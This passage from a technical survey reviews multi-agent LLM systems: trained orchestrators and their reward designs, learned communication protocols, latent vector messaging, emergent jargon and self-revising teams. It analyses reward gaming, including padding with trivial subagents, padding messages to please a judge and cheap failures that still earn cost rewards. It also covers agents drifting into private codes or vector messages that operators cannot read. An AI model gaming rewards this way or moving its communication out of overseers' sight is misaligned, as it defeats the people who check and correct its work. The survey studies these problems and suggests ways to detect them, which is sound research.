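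Splitting the job helps only if the two halves are independent. If the second half needs the result of the first, the orchestrator must launch the second half in a later stage. The first stage then takes $1 + 6 = 7$ critical steps and the second takes $1 + 5 = 6$, for a total of 13, which is more than the undivided job takes. A limit on critical steps therefore rewards an orchestrator for learning which parts of a job depend on each other.

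The measure counts slow and fast steps alike and ignores the total amount of work. If the orchestrator added 50 subagents that each took 6 pointless steps, the longest path would stay at 7 steps while the team's total rose from 21 to 321. A team trained on this measure alone could therefore finish quickly but cost far more to run.

### What the Kimi results show

According to Kimi Team's announcement, the swarm runs up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls on a single task. Zhang reports that the next version, K2.6, raised these figures to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Zhang treats them as the company's claims about deployment, which nobody has independently reproduced.

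On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. Kimi Team presents this as a gain of 17.8 points, but the single agent failed automatically whenever its notes outgrew the model's context. When it could discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, which reduced the swarm's lead to 3.5 points. Most of the swarm's advantage therefore came from handling long tasks, which a single agent can also do with this much simpler method. The swarm did reach its score in fewer critical steps.

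On WideSearch, where an agent collects many items of information and loses marks for both missing and wrong ones, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%. The swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster, saving the most time at the highest target score. The second-largest gain, after BrowseComp's, was on Moonshot's own benchmark, where the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%, but that benchmark consists of tasks chosen to benefit from parallel work.

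These comparisons set a trained swarm against a single agent. Measuring what the training contributed would also require testing K2.5 with the same delegation tools but without that training. The published account of the reward omits the values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the schedule for reducing them and the formula for $r_{\text{parallel}}$. Both accuracy and the number of agents working in parallel rose during training, but without the schedule a reader can't tell whether parallel work kept growing after the bonus had faded. Moonshot released the finished model's weights, so outsiders can test the orchestrator even though they can't repeat its training.

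### Other orchestrators with fixed workers

Three more systems from 2026 keep the workers fixed and try to improve the orchestrator. They differ in what the orchestrator may do and in how they penalize it for the work it creates.

| System | What the orchestrator chooses | How it learns | How cost enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Use a tool, create subagents or give them work | Reinforcement learning | Limit on critical steps |
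| AOrchestra | Delegate one subtask, or finish | Imitation of good runs, or edits to its instructions | Cost informs the edits |
| ParaManager | Up to four calls at once to agents or tools, or finish | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Penalty for exceeding token and tool budgets |
| E3-Orch | An intermediate goal, then a plan for reaching it | Reinforcement learning | Comparison with alternative decisions |

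*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the orchestrator with the fewest options: it can only delegate or finish. Each delegation specifies an instruction, the context the subagent will see, its tools and the language model it runs on. The orchestrator has no tools for acting on the task, so it can't take over a subagent's job.

Much of AOrchestra's reported advantage needs no training. Using Gemini 3 Flash, the untrained system answered 80.0% of the questions in GAIA, a test of research and tool use, while the best comparison system on the same model answered 66.1%. However, with DeepSeek-V3.2 on a set of software repairs, it solved 76%, while a plain coding agent solved 84%. Ruan and colleagues then trained an orchestrator to imitate good runs, which raised its GAIA score by 11.5 points. In a separate experiment, a second model used the traces and their costs to rewrite the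 orchestrator's instructions, which cut the average cost by 18.5% and raised the score by 3 points. The cost reduction is the more convincing result, because 3 points amount to only five of the 165 questions in GAIA's public set.

In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained ParaManager, a four-billion-parameter model that directs models at least five times its size. ParaManager calls agents and ordinary tools in the same format. Each call returns a result and a status, which indicates whether the call worked, had a faulty format, failed during execution or ran out of time. ParaManager can then correct the call or try another agent.

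Its reward adds four scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{diversity}} + R_{\text{efficiency}}.$$

The first two reward a correct answer and properly formatted calls. Half of the diversity score goes to runs that average at least 1.25 calls per round, and the other half to runs that use at least three different tools. The efficiency score averages two parts, one for the length of the run and one for the cost of its tools. A run earns full marks on cost up to a target $C_{\text{tar}}$, and beyond it

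$$R_{\text{cost}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{2C_{\text{tar}} - C}{C_{\text{tar}}}\right),$$

which reaches zero at twice the target. With ParaManager's target of 8 units, a run costing 12 would score 0.5.

Because the terms have equal weights, a wrong answer can earn as much as a right one. A cheap, well-formatted run that uses three tools in parallel and gets the answer wrong earns $0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3$. An equally cheap and well-formatted run that gets the answer right with a single tool also earns $1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3$, because it scores nothing for diversity. The formula has no counterpart to Moonshot's fading weights, so nothing in it corrects this as training goes on.

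ParaManager still averaged 70.5% across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, compared with 66.5% for a version that could make only one call at a time and 66.9% for the best single model taking a majority vote over eight answers. On the mathematics tests, parallel calls raised accuracy from 76.5% to 82.3% and cut the average time from 660 to 529 seconds, but used about 18% more tokens. With three larger models that were not used in its training, ParaManager averaged 86.5% on mathematics, only 1.6 points above the best of those models with majority voting.

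It is less clear that ParaManager learned which model to use for which task. After training, it divided its calls almost evenly among its three models (34.2%, 33.1% and 32.6%). Yuan and colleagues interpret this as balancing the models' complementary strengths, but picking a model at random would give similar shares. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points when the orchestrator could use only one model, so having several does help, but that benefit could come from getting varied answers without any skill in matching models to tasks.

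*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, published at the end of September 2026) provides better evidence of such skill. Its orchestrator first proposes a milestone, an intermediate goal that can be checked. It then writes a plan that breaks the milestone into subtasks, assigns each to an executor (the paper's term for a subagent) and records which subtasks need the results of others. Independent subtasks run in parallel. The orchestrator sees the results before it proposes the next milestone, so it never has to plan the whole job in advance.

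The training rewards success, low cost and plans that are complete enough to run. To judge a milestone or plan, it runs the task onwards from that point several times, which also helps with credit assignment. If $k$ of $n$ runs succeed, the success reward is the estimated probability that the decision is better than one with no successes in $n$ runs. One success in one run scores 0.83 and four in four scores above 0.99, though both are perfect records, because four runs are stronger evidence. No successes gives 0.5. For cost, the training compares a decision with alternatives taken from the same point in the run:

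$$R_{\text{cost}} = \frac{\text{average cost of the alternatives} - \text{cost of this decision}}{\text{standard deviation of those costs}}.$$

The average includes the decision itself, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. This measures cost relative to the task's difficulty, whereas ParaManager applies the same budget to easy and hard questions. Neither system requires success for the cost reward, so a low-cost failure can also earn it.

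With small executors, E3-Orch solved 20.5% of GAIA, compared with 17.2% for the best other method. Its lead ranged from 0.7 to 3.8 points across seven benchmarks and two sets of executors. When Liu and colleagues removed the cost reward, the executors wrote 24% to 82% more tokens and accuracy fell slightly, so the reward saved tokens without reducing accuracy.

Over training, the orchestrator raised the share of calls it sent to the cheaper of two executors from 59% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems, and lowered it from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. Random choice would not produce this pattern. Liu and colleagues attribute it partly to task difficulty, but that explanation fits GAIA poorly, because the cheaper executor's share rose to 77% on GAIA even though it is much harder for this team than ALFWorld. Perhaps the stronger executor added too little on GAIA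 to justify its price.

E3-Orch also recovers one advantage of the contract net, the ability to use agents that are added later. Its orchestrator reads a profile of each executor's abilities, cost and tools, which works rather like a standing bid and likewise has to be accurate. When Liu and colleagues added a third executor after training, E3-Orch's performance improved, while MasRouter, another trained system, lost between 7.8 and 9.0 points when they extended its pool or its profiles.

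### Never delegating, and delegating for nothing

A trained orchestrator can fail by doing everything itself, which Kimi Team calls serial collapse. This is hard to escape because the training method samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If none of the attempts creates a subagent, the comparison can't show that delegating would have worked better. A bonus for creating subagents also has no effect until at least one attempt creates one.

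Yuan and colleagues saw a collapse of this kind when they started reinforcement learning without imitation training. The untrained orchestrator rarely wrote calls that would run, so most early attempts ended in errors, and it increasingly answered directly in a single turn. Training it first to imitate 4,470 successful runs prevented this. Where possible, the researchers chose runs that had recovered from a failed call, so the orchestrator also learned that it could repair errors.

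In a trace of serial collapse, the orchestrator makes every tool call and there are no creation or assignment events. That can also be the right behaviour, for instance when the task is to fix a typo in a named file. Developers can therefore detect collapse by checking whether delegation disappears during training on tasks whose parts are known to be independent. Like imitation and a temporary bonus, a tight limit on critical steps works against collapse. With a limit of 12, the team in the earlier example would finish in 11 critical steps, while a lone agent would need 20 for the same work and reach the limit before finishing.

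The bonus can cause the opposite failure, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents that contribute nothing. Kimi Team calls this spurious parallelism. The subagents stop without a result, repeat one another's searches or return findings that the rest of the run doesn't use. The longest path stays about as long as before.

Moonshot's reward for finished subtasks discourages creating subagents that never complete anything, but it doesn't discourage an orchestrator from handing out trivial work. If 20 subagents each open one irrelevant page and report back, all 20 count as finished and the orchestrator receives the full bonus. The shrinking weights eventually remove this incentive. Until then, only the score for the solution discourages such padding, and only if the padding makes the solution worse. A penalty on total tokens or tool use, as in ParaManager and E3-Orch, discourages useless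 subagents from the start. Too high a penalty could bring back serial collapse, since a single agent often incurs the smallest penalty.

A developer can find padding in a trace by checking whether each returned message is used in a later assignment or the final answer. E3-Orch's plans make this easier because they list which subtasks depend on which results. But an unused result can still be useful. A subagent that searches a folder and finds nothing has ruled that folder out, and a second agent that checks a sum may confirm the answer without changing it.

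### Learning when to stop

All of these orchestrators can decide to stop, and reinforcement learning affects that decision in at least some of them. ParaManager's final answer is one of its actions, so training changes how likely it is to stop. E3-Orch chooses after each milestone whether to start another round, and by the end of training it used about 27 steps per task, compared with 36 for a version trained by the standard method. Zhang found in May 2026 that no method in the survey trained the stopping decision, but this refers to explicit training. The survey included ParaManager, whose reward has no term for stopping at the right moment.

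A reward for the whole run gives little information about whether the team stopped at the right time. If a repair team submits a change that fails the tests, the low score could mean that it stopped one check too early or that it had been editing the wrong file from the start. If the change passes, a penalty for extra work discourages the last three checks, even though they might have caught a fault in a different program. Developers still fall back on fixed limits. ParaManager has to finish within 12 rounds, and Moonshot allowed its orchestrator 15 steps on BrowseComp, however close it was to an answer.

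## Training agents to decide what to tell each other

When a subagent in Moonshot's swarm finishes, the orchestrator receives only a single message about its work. Even a sensible division of the work can fail if that message leaves out what the next agent needs. A designer can specify what each agent must report, but agents can also learn this. Researchers have trained agents to exchange lists of numbers, invented words and ordinary English, and more recently have had a language model write the protocol as a program.

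### How the task's error trains a message

CommNet, which Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, Arthur Szlam and Rob Fergus published in 2016, is the simplest case. Each agent $j$ has an internal state $h_j$, a list of numbers that summarises what it has observed. At each communication step, its next state depends on its own state and the average of the others':

$$h_j^{\text{next}} = f\Big(h_j,\; \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k\neq j} h_k\Big).$$

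Here $N$ is the number of agents and $f$ is a neural network that they can all share. After a few such steps, each agent picks an action. Nobody specifies what the numbers should mean. Every operation is smooth, so training can trace the error in one agent's action back through the average to the agents whose states were averaged, and adjust the network that produced those states.

A toy version with two agents shows the effect. A sender sees a number $x$, either 1 or −1, and a receiver has to output the same number. The sender transmits $wx$ and the receiver multiplies it by $v$, so the output is $vwx$ and half the squared error is $\tfrac12(1-vw)^2$. One gradient descent step with learning rate 1 adds $(1-vw)\,v$ to $w$ and $(1-vw)\,w$ to $v$. If both start at 0.5, both move to 0.875, and the output rises from 25% to 77% of its correct value. The sender learns to send a stronger signal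 even though the loss measures only the receiver's output. If $v$ is 0, the receiver ignores the message, so the sender's update is also 0.

If both numbers start at −0.5 instead, both move to −0.875 and the pair does equally well, but a negative number now stands for 1. A sender from one pair and a receiver from the other would therefore get the sign wrong every time. The meaning of the message is an arbitrary convention that works only because the other agents follow it.

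CommNet's averaging allows the same network to serve teams of different sizes, but it also hides who sent each message. If one of three teammates spots an enemy, the receiver gets the same average no matter which one it was, unless the agents learn to include their identity in the message.

### Learning to pick up a new protocol

An agent that has learned one communication protocol may be useless to a team that uses another. In *Learning to Learn to Communicate*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2019) therefore meta-trained an agent to learn new protocols. Their method, L2C, first trains many populations of agents, each with its own protocol. It then trains a further agent to do well in each population after a few updates, and places that agent in a population it has not encountered before. The populations correspond to tasks in MAML.

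Gupta, Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *Seeded self-play for language learning*, tested this on a simple game. A speaker sees an object with several properties, such as a blue shaded triangle, and describes it with a few symbols. A listener then has to reconstruct the object from those symbols. The new language was a hand-coded stand-in for human language, with one symbol for each colour, shape and so on. A listener without meta-training needed about 150 examples to get above 95% accuracy, while a meta-trained one needed about 60. The number fell to 20 when the training populations had started from a small sample of the hand-coded language and returned to it regularly while practising. These populations may have begun closer to the test language, which would make the last figure too favourable.

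With only five populations in meta-training, the listener overfitted to them, and its performance on a new population got worse as meta-training went on. With more than ten, it learned a new population's language faster than a listener without meta-training.

Adding populations with different random starts has its limits, according to Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*. They argue that agents in a fixed population gradually adapt to one another until they share the same habits, and then there is little left for a newcomer to learn from. Their method keeps adding to the population during training. To train a listener, it goes through three phases again and again:

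- **Meta-learning.** The listener trains, using MAML, with speakers saved from earlier rounds.
- **Practice for reward.** The newest speaker plays the game with the updated listener. Both roles earn 1 for a correct guess and lose 0.1 for a wrong one.
- **Study of human language.** That speaker trains again on descriptions written by people, and then joins the saved speakers.

The method trains a speaker in the same way, with the roles reversed. Each saved partner counts as one task for MAML. The listener practises on some objects before the update and is scored on different ones after it, so it can't score well by memorising. Gupta and colleagues also tried first-order MAML and a similar shortcut called Reptile, and both performed about as well as the full method.

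Gupta and colleagues used two games. In one, the speaker describes a photograph in English and the listener must pick that photograph out of ten. In the other, the speaker translates an English sentence into German and the listener must find the original among 15 similar sentences. The agents had 5,000 human examples per game and a vocabulary of only 100 words.

In both games, agents trained with the new method identified the target more often than agents trained with L2C or the other methods tested. Their English was also the closest to human captions. BLEU scores the overlap in wording with a human reference from 0 to 100. On photographs, the new method scored 29.3, compared with 25.4 for L2C and 24.2 for agents trained only on captions. Agents trained with the new method on one photograph collection and tested on another reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 59.7% for agents trained only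 on captions.

The method also did best with human partners, though pairs of people still did better. The 45 student participants did not play consecutive games with the same agent. Otherwise they might have learned its odd habits, such as using "onion" to mean "cat", and its English would have seemed better than it was from the scores. The test of the listener was easier than ordinary conversation, because Gupta and colleagues discarded human descriptions that other participants interpreted inconsistently or that differed too much in wording from the dataset's captions.

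When the experiment used 2,000 captions instead of 5,000, agents trained on no human language scored highest in the photograph game. Their BLEU score was about zero. They had developed a private code that worked better between them than English did, and the reward for correct guesses gave them no reason to use words a person could understand.

### One protocol for teams of different sizes

A team may have three members on one task and ten on the next, each with different things to observe. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2026) presents MCS, a method that learns a single communication protocol for a set of such tasks.

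MCS describes what an agent sees as a list of entities, such as teammates, enemies or objects, with the same features for each. A network turns this list, whatever its length, into a message of ten numbers. MCS then scores how much each message matters to each possible receiver, and blocks those below a threshold, usually 0.5. The receiver feeds the remaining messages one by one into a small recurrent network and averages the results. This combined message determines which entities the receiver pays most attention to in its own view.

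The task's error trains all of this, as in CommNet, but Zhu and colleagues add a second source of training. A predictor network tries to guess the sender's action from its message, and the sender's network learns to make the guess easier. This raises a lower bound on the mutual information between actions $A$ and messages $M$, which measures how much a message reduces uncertainty about the action:

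$$I(A;M) = H(A) - H(A\mid M) \;\geq\; H(A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a\mid m)\big].$$

$H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the action before the message, and $q(a \mid m)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the action taken. The inequality holds because no predictor can achieve a higher average log-probability than the true probabilities do. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go left or right, so $H(A)$ is one bit. If the predictor always gives probability 0.9 to the action taken, the message carries at least $1 + \log_2 0.9 \approx 0.85$ bits about the action.

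Zhu and colleagues tested MCS on five sets of tasks. In AliceBob, an agent can collect a diamond only while a partner stands on the button of the same colour. Two other sets are battles from the video game StarCraft II, and the last is simulated football. The table gives average win rates. The methods in the middle column also learn all the tasks in a set together but exchange no messages, while those in the last column communicate but learn each task separately.

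| Task set | MCS | Best multi-task method without messages | Best single-task method with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliceBob, two agents | 98% | 99% | 0% |
| AliceBob, three agents | 98% | 83% | 0% |
| StarCraft, marines | 68% | 69% | 6% |
| StarCraft, stalkers and zealots | 91% | 41% | 4% |
| Football | 78% | 67% | 1% |

MCS has a large lead in one set, smaller leads in two, and is level in the others. The two methods in the last column can send messages but almost never won, which shows that this ability helps little on its own. Zhu and colleagues attribute their poor results to training on a single batch of experience, so beating them is only weak evidence that MCS has a good protocol. The comparison with silent methods is fairer, but those methods also differ from MCS in other ways. Zhu and colleagues removed the message filter and the predictor from MCS to see what each contributed,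 but they did not report a version without messages, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from communication.

The other tests support some of the design. When the researchers replaced the recurrent network with a plain average, the win rate fell from 98% to 50% in two-agent AliceBob and from 92% to 74% in the stalker and zealot battles. Zhu and colleagues say this is because averaging ignores how the agents depend on one another. That can hardly be the whole reason in a team of two, where each agent hears from only one partner. Sending fewer messages helped in the marine battles, where MCS tended to do better with a stricter threshold, but a strict threshold did harm in most of the other sets.

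MCS was trained and tested on the same tasks. It shows that one protocol can cover several tasks and team sizes, which is useful, but L2C agents are tested on protocols they have never seen, which is harder.

### A protocol written as code

In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) use a language model to design the agents' messages. The model reads a description of the task and of everything each agent can observe, then writes a program that turns observations into messages. The agents train with this program and don't call the language model while they play.

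Their method, LMAC, judges a protocol by how well it lets every agent work out the full state of the game. The researchers first record 5,000 plays. They train a decoder to estimate the state from what one agent has seen and been told, and compare its estimate $\hat{s}$ with the true value $s$. For agent $i$, item $d$ (such as an enemy's position) and time $t$, the agent counts as informed if the error is small enough:

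$$\chi^{i}_{d,t} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } (\hat{s}^{\,i}_{d,t}-s_{d,t})^2 \leq \alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The language model revises its program twice. The first revision uses the success rate, which is how often each agent is informed about each item, and adds what is missing. The second uses the variance in this between agents. Teams with the same success rate can differ in variance. If five of ten agents always know where the enemy is and the other five never do, the success rate is 50% and the variance is 0.25 at every moment. If all ten know it half of the time and none know it the rest of the time, the success rate is still 50% but the variance is zero. A team that has to attack together can use the knowledge only in the second case.

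One StarCraft task illustrates the revisions. Ten Banelings, units that attack by exploding, must converge on an enemy Roach, and an Overseer provides the positions they need.

1. The first program sends the Roach's position relative to the Overseer. This is of limited use to a Baneling that does not know where the Overseer is.
2. The next version adds the Overseer's relative position and recent history.
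3. Some Banelings still can't tell which teammates they are looking at, so the final version adds a fixed reference point and a name for each teammate in view.

A person can read each version of the program and see why the model changed it. Seeing how the Banelings use the messages is harder, because each Baneling compresses the messages into an internal state before it acts.

Bae and colleagues also tested LMAC on battles in which the units and their positions change every time. The win rates below are percentages averaged over five training runs.

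| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 61.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| Every agent shares all it observes | 18.4 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| Best of the earlier protocols tested | 63.8 | 51.9 | 38.8 |
| Every agent receives the full state | 64.8 | 56.4 | 40.1 |
| LMAC | 67.9 | 58.0 | 42.2 |

LMAC beats the same learning method without messages by 6 to 10 points. Its lead over agents that receive the full state is at most about 3 points, which is within the spread between runs, and its reported scores use whichever threshold $\alpha$ worked best. The clearest result, in the second row, is that agents that share everything do far worse than agents that share nothing, because each has to find the useful items among many irrelevant ones.

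On a separate set of four battles that depend heavily on communication, the first program won 68.5% of the time, the first revision 77.8% and the second 82.9%. The protocol only partly explains the final figure. Keeping the finished program but removing a training term that discourages redundant content in each agent's internal state lowered the win rate to 66.5%, below that of the unrevised program. LMAC needs recorded plays in which the true state is known, and a description of what the agents observe. A game can supply both, but for a software-repair team, nobody can write down the full state of a large repository and its bug in the same way.

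### Plain language, structured text or internal vectors

Language-model agents can already communicate in ordinary language, so nobody has to invent a protocol for them. This is slow, because the sender has to write its message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the receiver has to read it. Designers can ask for a stricter format such as JSON, a notation of labelled fields, or they can skip text and pass the model's internal numbers directly from one agent to another, which is known as latent communication.

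*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods of latent communication, which differ mainly in what they send. Some send embeddings, the vectors that represent a model's input, and others send hidden states, the vectors that the model's layers compute from that input. The richest option is the key-value cache, the intermediate results that a model stores for every token it has processed. A receiver with this cache can continue as if it had read the sender's text itself.

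The usual argument for sending vectors instead of text is that they can carry more information. Liu estimates that one token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a single hidden state can hold more than 40,000. Choosing one word also discards information about the alternatives and the sender's confidence. But a vector may not use all of its capacity for useful information, and a text message can contain many tokens.

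*HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared several forms of message in two-round debates between three agents, all running on a language model with about a billion parameters. In the paper's own method, also called HyLaT, each message consists of six vectors that carry the reasoning and a short text that gives the answer. The table shows averages over eight sets of questions, with tokens and seconds counted per question for the whole debate.

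| Form of message | Accuracy | Tokens | Seconds | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language, untrained | 49.5% | 1,248 | 13.2 | Reasoning and answers |
| Structured text, untrained | 49.9% | 1,718 | 18.2 | Reasoning and answers, if the format is familiar |
| Plain language, trained | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 | Reasoning and answers |
| Vectors until the final round, trained | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 | Final answers only |
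| HyLaT, trained | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 | Answers in every round |

Structured text was longer than plain language. However, these agents had only been told to use formats such as JSON, which a small model may handle clumsily, so the figure is weak evidence about a format that a designer fixes in advance.

HyLaT cuts tokens by 94%, from 1,248 to 72, but training the agents on the same data in plain language already removes more than half of the original tokens. Compared with this fairer baseline, HyLaT still uses 86% fewer tokens and 73% less time, and loses 0.6 points of accuracy. The extra capacity of vectors did not produce better answers in this test, since the agents that wrote everything out were slightly more accurate than both groups that used vectors.

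There are no correct vectors for the model to imitate, so Mou and colleagues train it indirectly. The model processes each example twice, once with the reasoning written out and once with vectors in its place. Training pushes the model's internal state just before the answer to be the same in both cases, so the vectors have to contain whatever in the reasoning leads to the answer. The agents then train on conversations in which they receive each other's vectors. Without this second stage, accuracy fell to 43.6%, and 22% of the messages were malformed.

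A person who reads a HyLaT conversation sees what each agent concluded in each round, but not why. That matters for mistakes like the one about the slowest-read book. A reader of that trace could find the missing caveat, but a reader of a HyLaT trace couldn't tell whether the vectors contained it.

Liu points out that exchanging vectors also requires the sender and receiver to have the same underlying model, or a trained translation between their models, and the operator to have access to the models' internals. An orchestrator that can call any model on the market, like those described earlier, would therefore have to use text with most of them. Liu recommends latent messages for intermediate steps between closely linked agents when speed is critical, and natural language wherever people need to check the work.

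### When a judge rewards the messages

The result of a task is a weak signal for training individual messages, especially when the task is long. A designer can add to the reward a score from another language model that judges how helpful each message is, but this can teach agents to pad their messages.

Suppose a locator can send one of two reports. The short one names a file and a line, and the team then fixes the bug 70% of the time. The long one lists twenty candidate files with a paragraph on each, which distracts the editor, so the team succeeds only 60% of the time. The judge scores the long report 0.9 because it is more thorough, and the short one 0.5. If the judge's score counts half as much as the result, the average reward is $0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.95$ for the short report and $0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1.05$ for the long one. Training will then favour the long report, even though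 the team fixes fewer bugs with it. In this example, that happens whenever the judge's weight is above 0.25.

A designer could instead score a message by its effect on the receiver, but that can cause padding too. LMAC scores messages this way by checking what each agent can reconstruct. When Bae and colleagues set the threshold $\alpha$ very low, almost nothing counted as known, so the language model kept adding to the messages. The win rate was 77.2%, compared with 82.9% for a more lenient threshold. LMAC used no judge, and its language model revised a program where other systems train weights, but the padding again arose because the score for messages rose with something other than the team's success.

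The remedies resemble those for useless subagents. A designer can penalize every token, or reduce the judge's weight to zero during training, as Moonshot did with its bonus for creating subagents. A hard limit such as MCS's ten numbers keeps the message from growing, although the sender may still fill it with information the receiver doesn't need. None of these remedies makes messages readable, and a length penalty may lead agents to use abbreviations that outsiders can't understand.

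### Jargon that nobody trained

Agents can also develop private terms without any reward for their messages. In September 2026 the AI company Emergence reported a study in which agents that lived together developed a shared jargon, though nobody had trained them to invent a language. The agents in the photograph game, by contrast, developed their private code over thousands of rounds of training to guess correctly.

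Language-model agents can develop jargon more simply, because their output depends on the text they are given. If one agent coins a name for a recurring problem and the name ends up in shared notes, the other agents will read it and probably use it. The name can spread without any change to the models' weights. In a repair team, "a Tuesday bug" might come to mean a test that fails only when the weekly backup is running.

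Shared jargon doesn't seem to be evidence that agents want to hide anything. Surgeons and pilots also use terms that outsiders don't understand, and nobody takes that as a sign of concealment. But jargon may still make agents harder to oversee. A newcomer to a human profession can use a dictionary, take a training course or ask what a word means, while the operator of a team of agents may have no such help.

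The jargon does harm if someone without the team's history can't work out what the messages mean. An operator could test this by showing a sample of messages to a person, or to a fresh copy of the model, and asking what the receiver is supposed to do in response to each one. If they can answer correctly with the help of a short glossary, the team has developed shorthand. If the glossary goes out of date within days, or the agents themselves disagree about its entries, the operator can no longer rely on the trace to find out what went wrong.

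## Letting a team rewrite its own roles and rules

Better ways of working can spread through a team's shared notes, as jargon does, and self-revising teams deliberately use their notes for this purpose. In Meta-Team, a system built by Hao and colleagues, agents follow a fixed series of steps to edit their notes and instructions after each task.

### From a finished task to an edited team

Each Meta-Team agent has a folder of text files containing its role, the lessons and skills it has picked up and its notes on teammates. When a task ends, an evaluator outside the team scores the result. Every agent that took part then receives the team's answer, the verdict, a diagnosis of the error and a record of the run. The revision has three levels:

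1. **Each agent reviews its own work.** It answers four questions, about its successes, its mistakes, any wasted effort and what to change next time. It can ask teammates how its output affected their work. It then writes a general lesson into its own instructions or saves a reusable skill.
2. **Agents that exchanged messages review them in pairs.** They reread only those messages and start a discussion if something went wrong. Each updates its profile of the other, which covers reliability, strengths, weaknesses and style, and the pair records a note on working together.
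3. **The team reviews its roster and shared rules.** Agents suggest changes, and one of them, acting as chairman, decides whether to add or remove a role or edit the rules that everyone reads.

Before saving changes, Meta-Team checks that roles are consistent, the tools exist, the files are in the right format and the budget allows the change. The team can also ask to retry the task with its new instructions. The checks catch broken edits, but an edit doesn't have to raise the score to be saved. A rule drawn from one unusual task could stay in force until a later review removes it.

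### Tracing one wrong answer

The question about the slowest-read book shows what each level contributes. One agent used a spreadsheet to calculate how many days the spreadsheet's owner had spent on each book. A second looked up the word counts online, and the planner divided each word count by the number of days. The correct answer was *Out of the Silent Planet*, but the word count found for it was an estimate that was too high. For example, if a 60,000-word book takes 50 days, the reading speed is 1,200 words a day. An estimate of 90,000 words would raise that to 1,800 and could make another book appear to be the slowest read.

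The agents didn't find the mistake by reviewing their own work, because each had done something reasonable. The planner then went over its messages with each teammate. It now knew the correct answer, so it looked for why this book had not come last and found a suspiciously high word count. It asked the searching agent, which confirmed that the figure was an estimate.

The pair recorded the lesson in a note. The planner, as chairman, then wrote the shared rule about sources and confidence levels for looked-up figures. It added that the team must recheck low-confidence figures before using them in an important calculation. The rule doesn't mention books, so it also applies to figures such as populations or prices.

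This discussion depended on the team being told the correct answer. Without that answer, the planner would have had a complete calculation and no reason to question the word count. The planner might have described the searching agent as reliable in its profile.

### How much revision helped

Hao and colleagues tested Meta-Team on six benchmarks. They split three of these in two, by software project, type of task or category of coding work, which gave nine sets of results. For each set, the team was revised on about 20 tasks, then frozen, and it attempted each held-out task three times. All agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

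The single agent averaged 56.8, the unrevised team 56.1 and the revised team 62.7. These averages combine pass rates with quality scores, so they are a rough summary. The revised team had the highest score in all nine sets. The largest gain over the unrevised team was on Ansible repairs, from 40.8% to 53.9%, and the smallest was on GAIA, from 74.7% to 77.3%. Six of the nine gains were statistically significant, but the one on GAIA, the source of the book question, was not.

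Learning from practice tasks didn't guarantee an improvement. Four other methods used the same practice tasks, and all of them averaged less than the single agent. The best of the four was MASFly, which has one analyst review the whole team's work and averaged 56.4. Hao and colleagues had to adapt some of these methods to the benchmarks, so the methods might have scored higher if their inventors had run them. AOrchestra, the orchestrator that can only delegate or finish, averaged 57.8 without any revision. Meta-Team therefore leads the strongest alternative by 4.9 points, although the paper emphasises its 6.3-point lead over MASFly.

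The researchers removed parts of the method to find out where the gain came from, then retested it on Ansible and on ResearchRubrics, a set of open-ended research questions.

| Version | Ansible | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Unrevised team | 40.8 | 49.5 |
| Full Meta-Team | 53.9 | 55.8 |
| No changes to agents' own instructions | 48.5 | 47.9 |
| No reviews in pairs | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| No changes to roster or shared rules | 51.9 | 52.1 |
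| One analyst reads the whole record | 49.8 | 52.9 |
| Separate analysts who do not confer | 44.5 | 51.0 |

Changes to the agents' instructions mattered most. Without them, the ResearchRubrics team did slightly worse than the team that had not revised itself at all. The last two rows suggest that discussion helps, although finding the agent at fault in a long trace is itself difficult.

The smaller differences are less certain because revising the same starting team again produces a different result. Hao and colleagues repeated the whole process three times, and the scores averaged 53.1 on Ansible (standard deviation 1.6) and 53.7 on ResearchRubrics (standard deviation 1.5). The 55.8 in the table for ResearchRubrics was therefore a better run than average. The version without reviews in pairs scored 54.4, which is also above the full method's average, so the ResearchRubrics result gives no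 clear evidence that those reviews help. The overall gain is more certain, since the unrevised team averaged 42.7 on Ansible and 49.3 on ResearchRubrics in the same repeats.

Some lessons also transferred to different work. Teams that had revised themselves on Python tasks beat both the single agent and the unrevised team on tasks in C, C++ and Java. In another test, a team revised itself on office tasks with about 96,000 tokens of material. It then did best at every other length tested from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens, but not at 8,000. The team had added two workers during revision, and its average pass rate fell by 3.6 points when the researchers limited it to two of its six agents. The extra workers therefore explain part of its success on this benchmark, and a human designer could also have added them.

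Revising all nine teams cost $348, about half of it for running the practice tasks. The same process cost $268 with MASFly. On Ansible, the revision cost $30 and each repair attempt in the final test cost about $1.09. The revision cost about as much as 27 more attempts, which is modest for a team that will handle hundreds of bugs but hard to justify for one that will handle only ten.

### Learning whom to ask without a chairman

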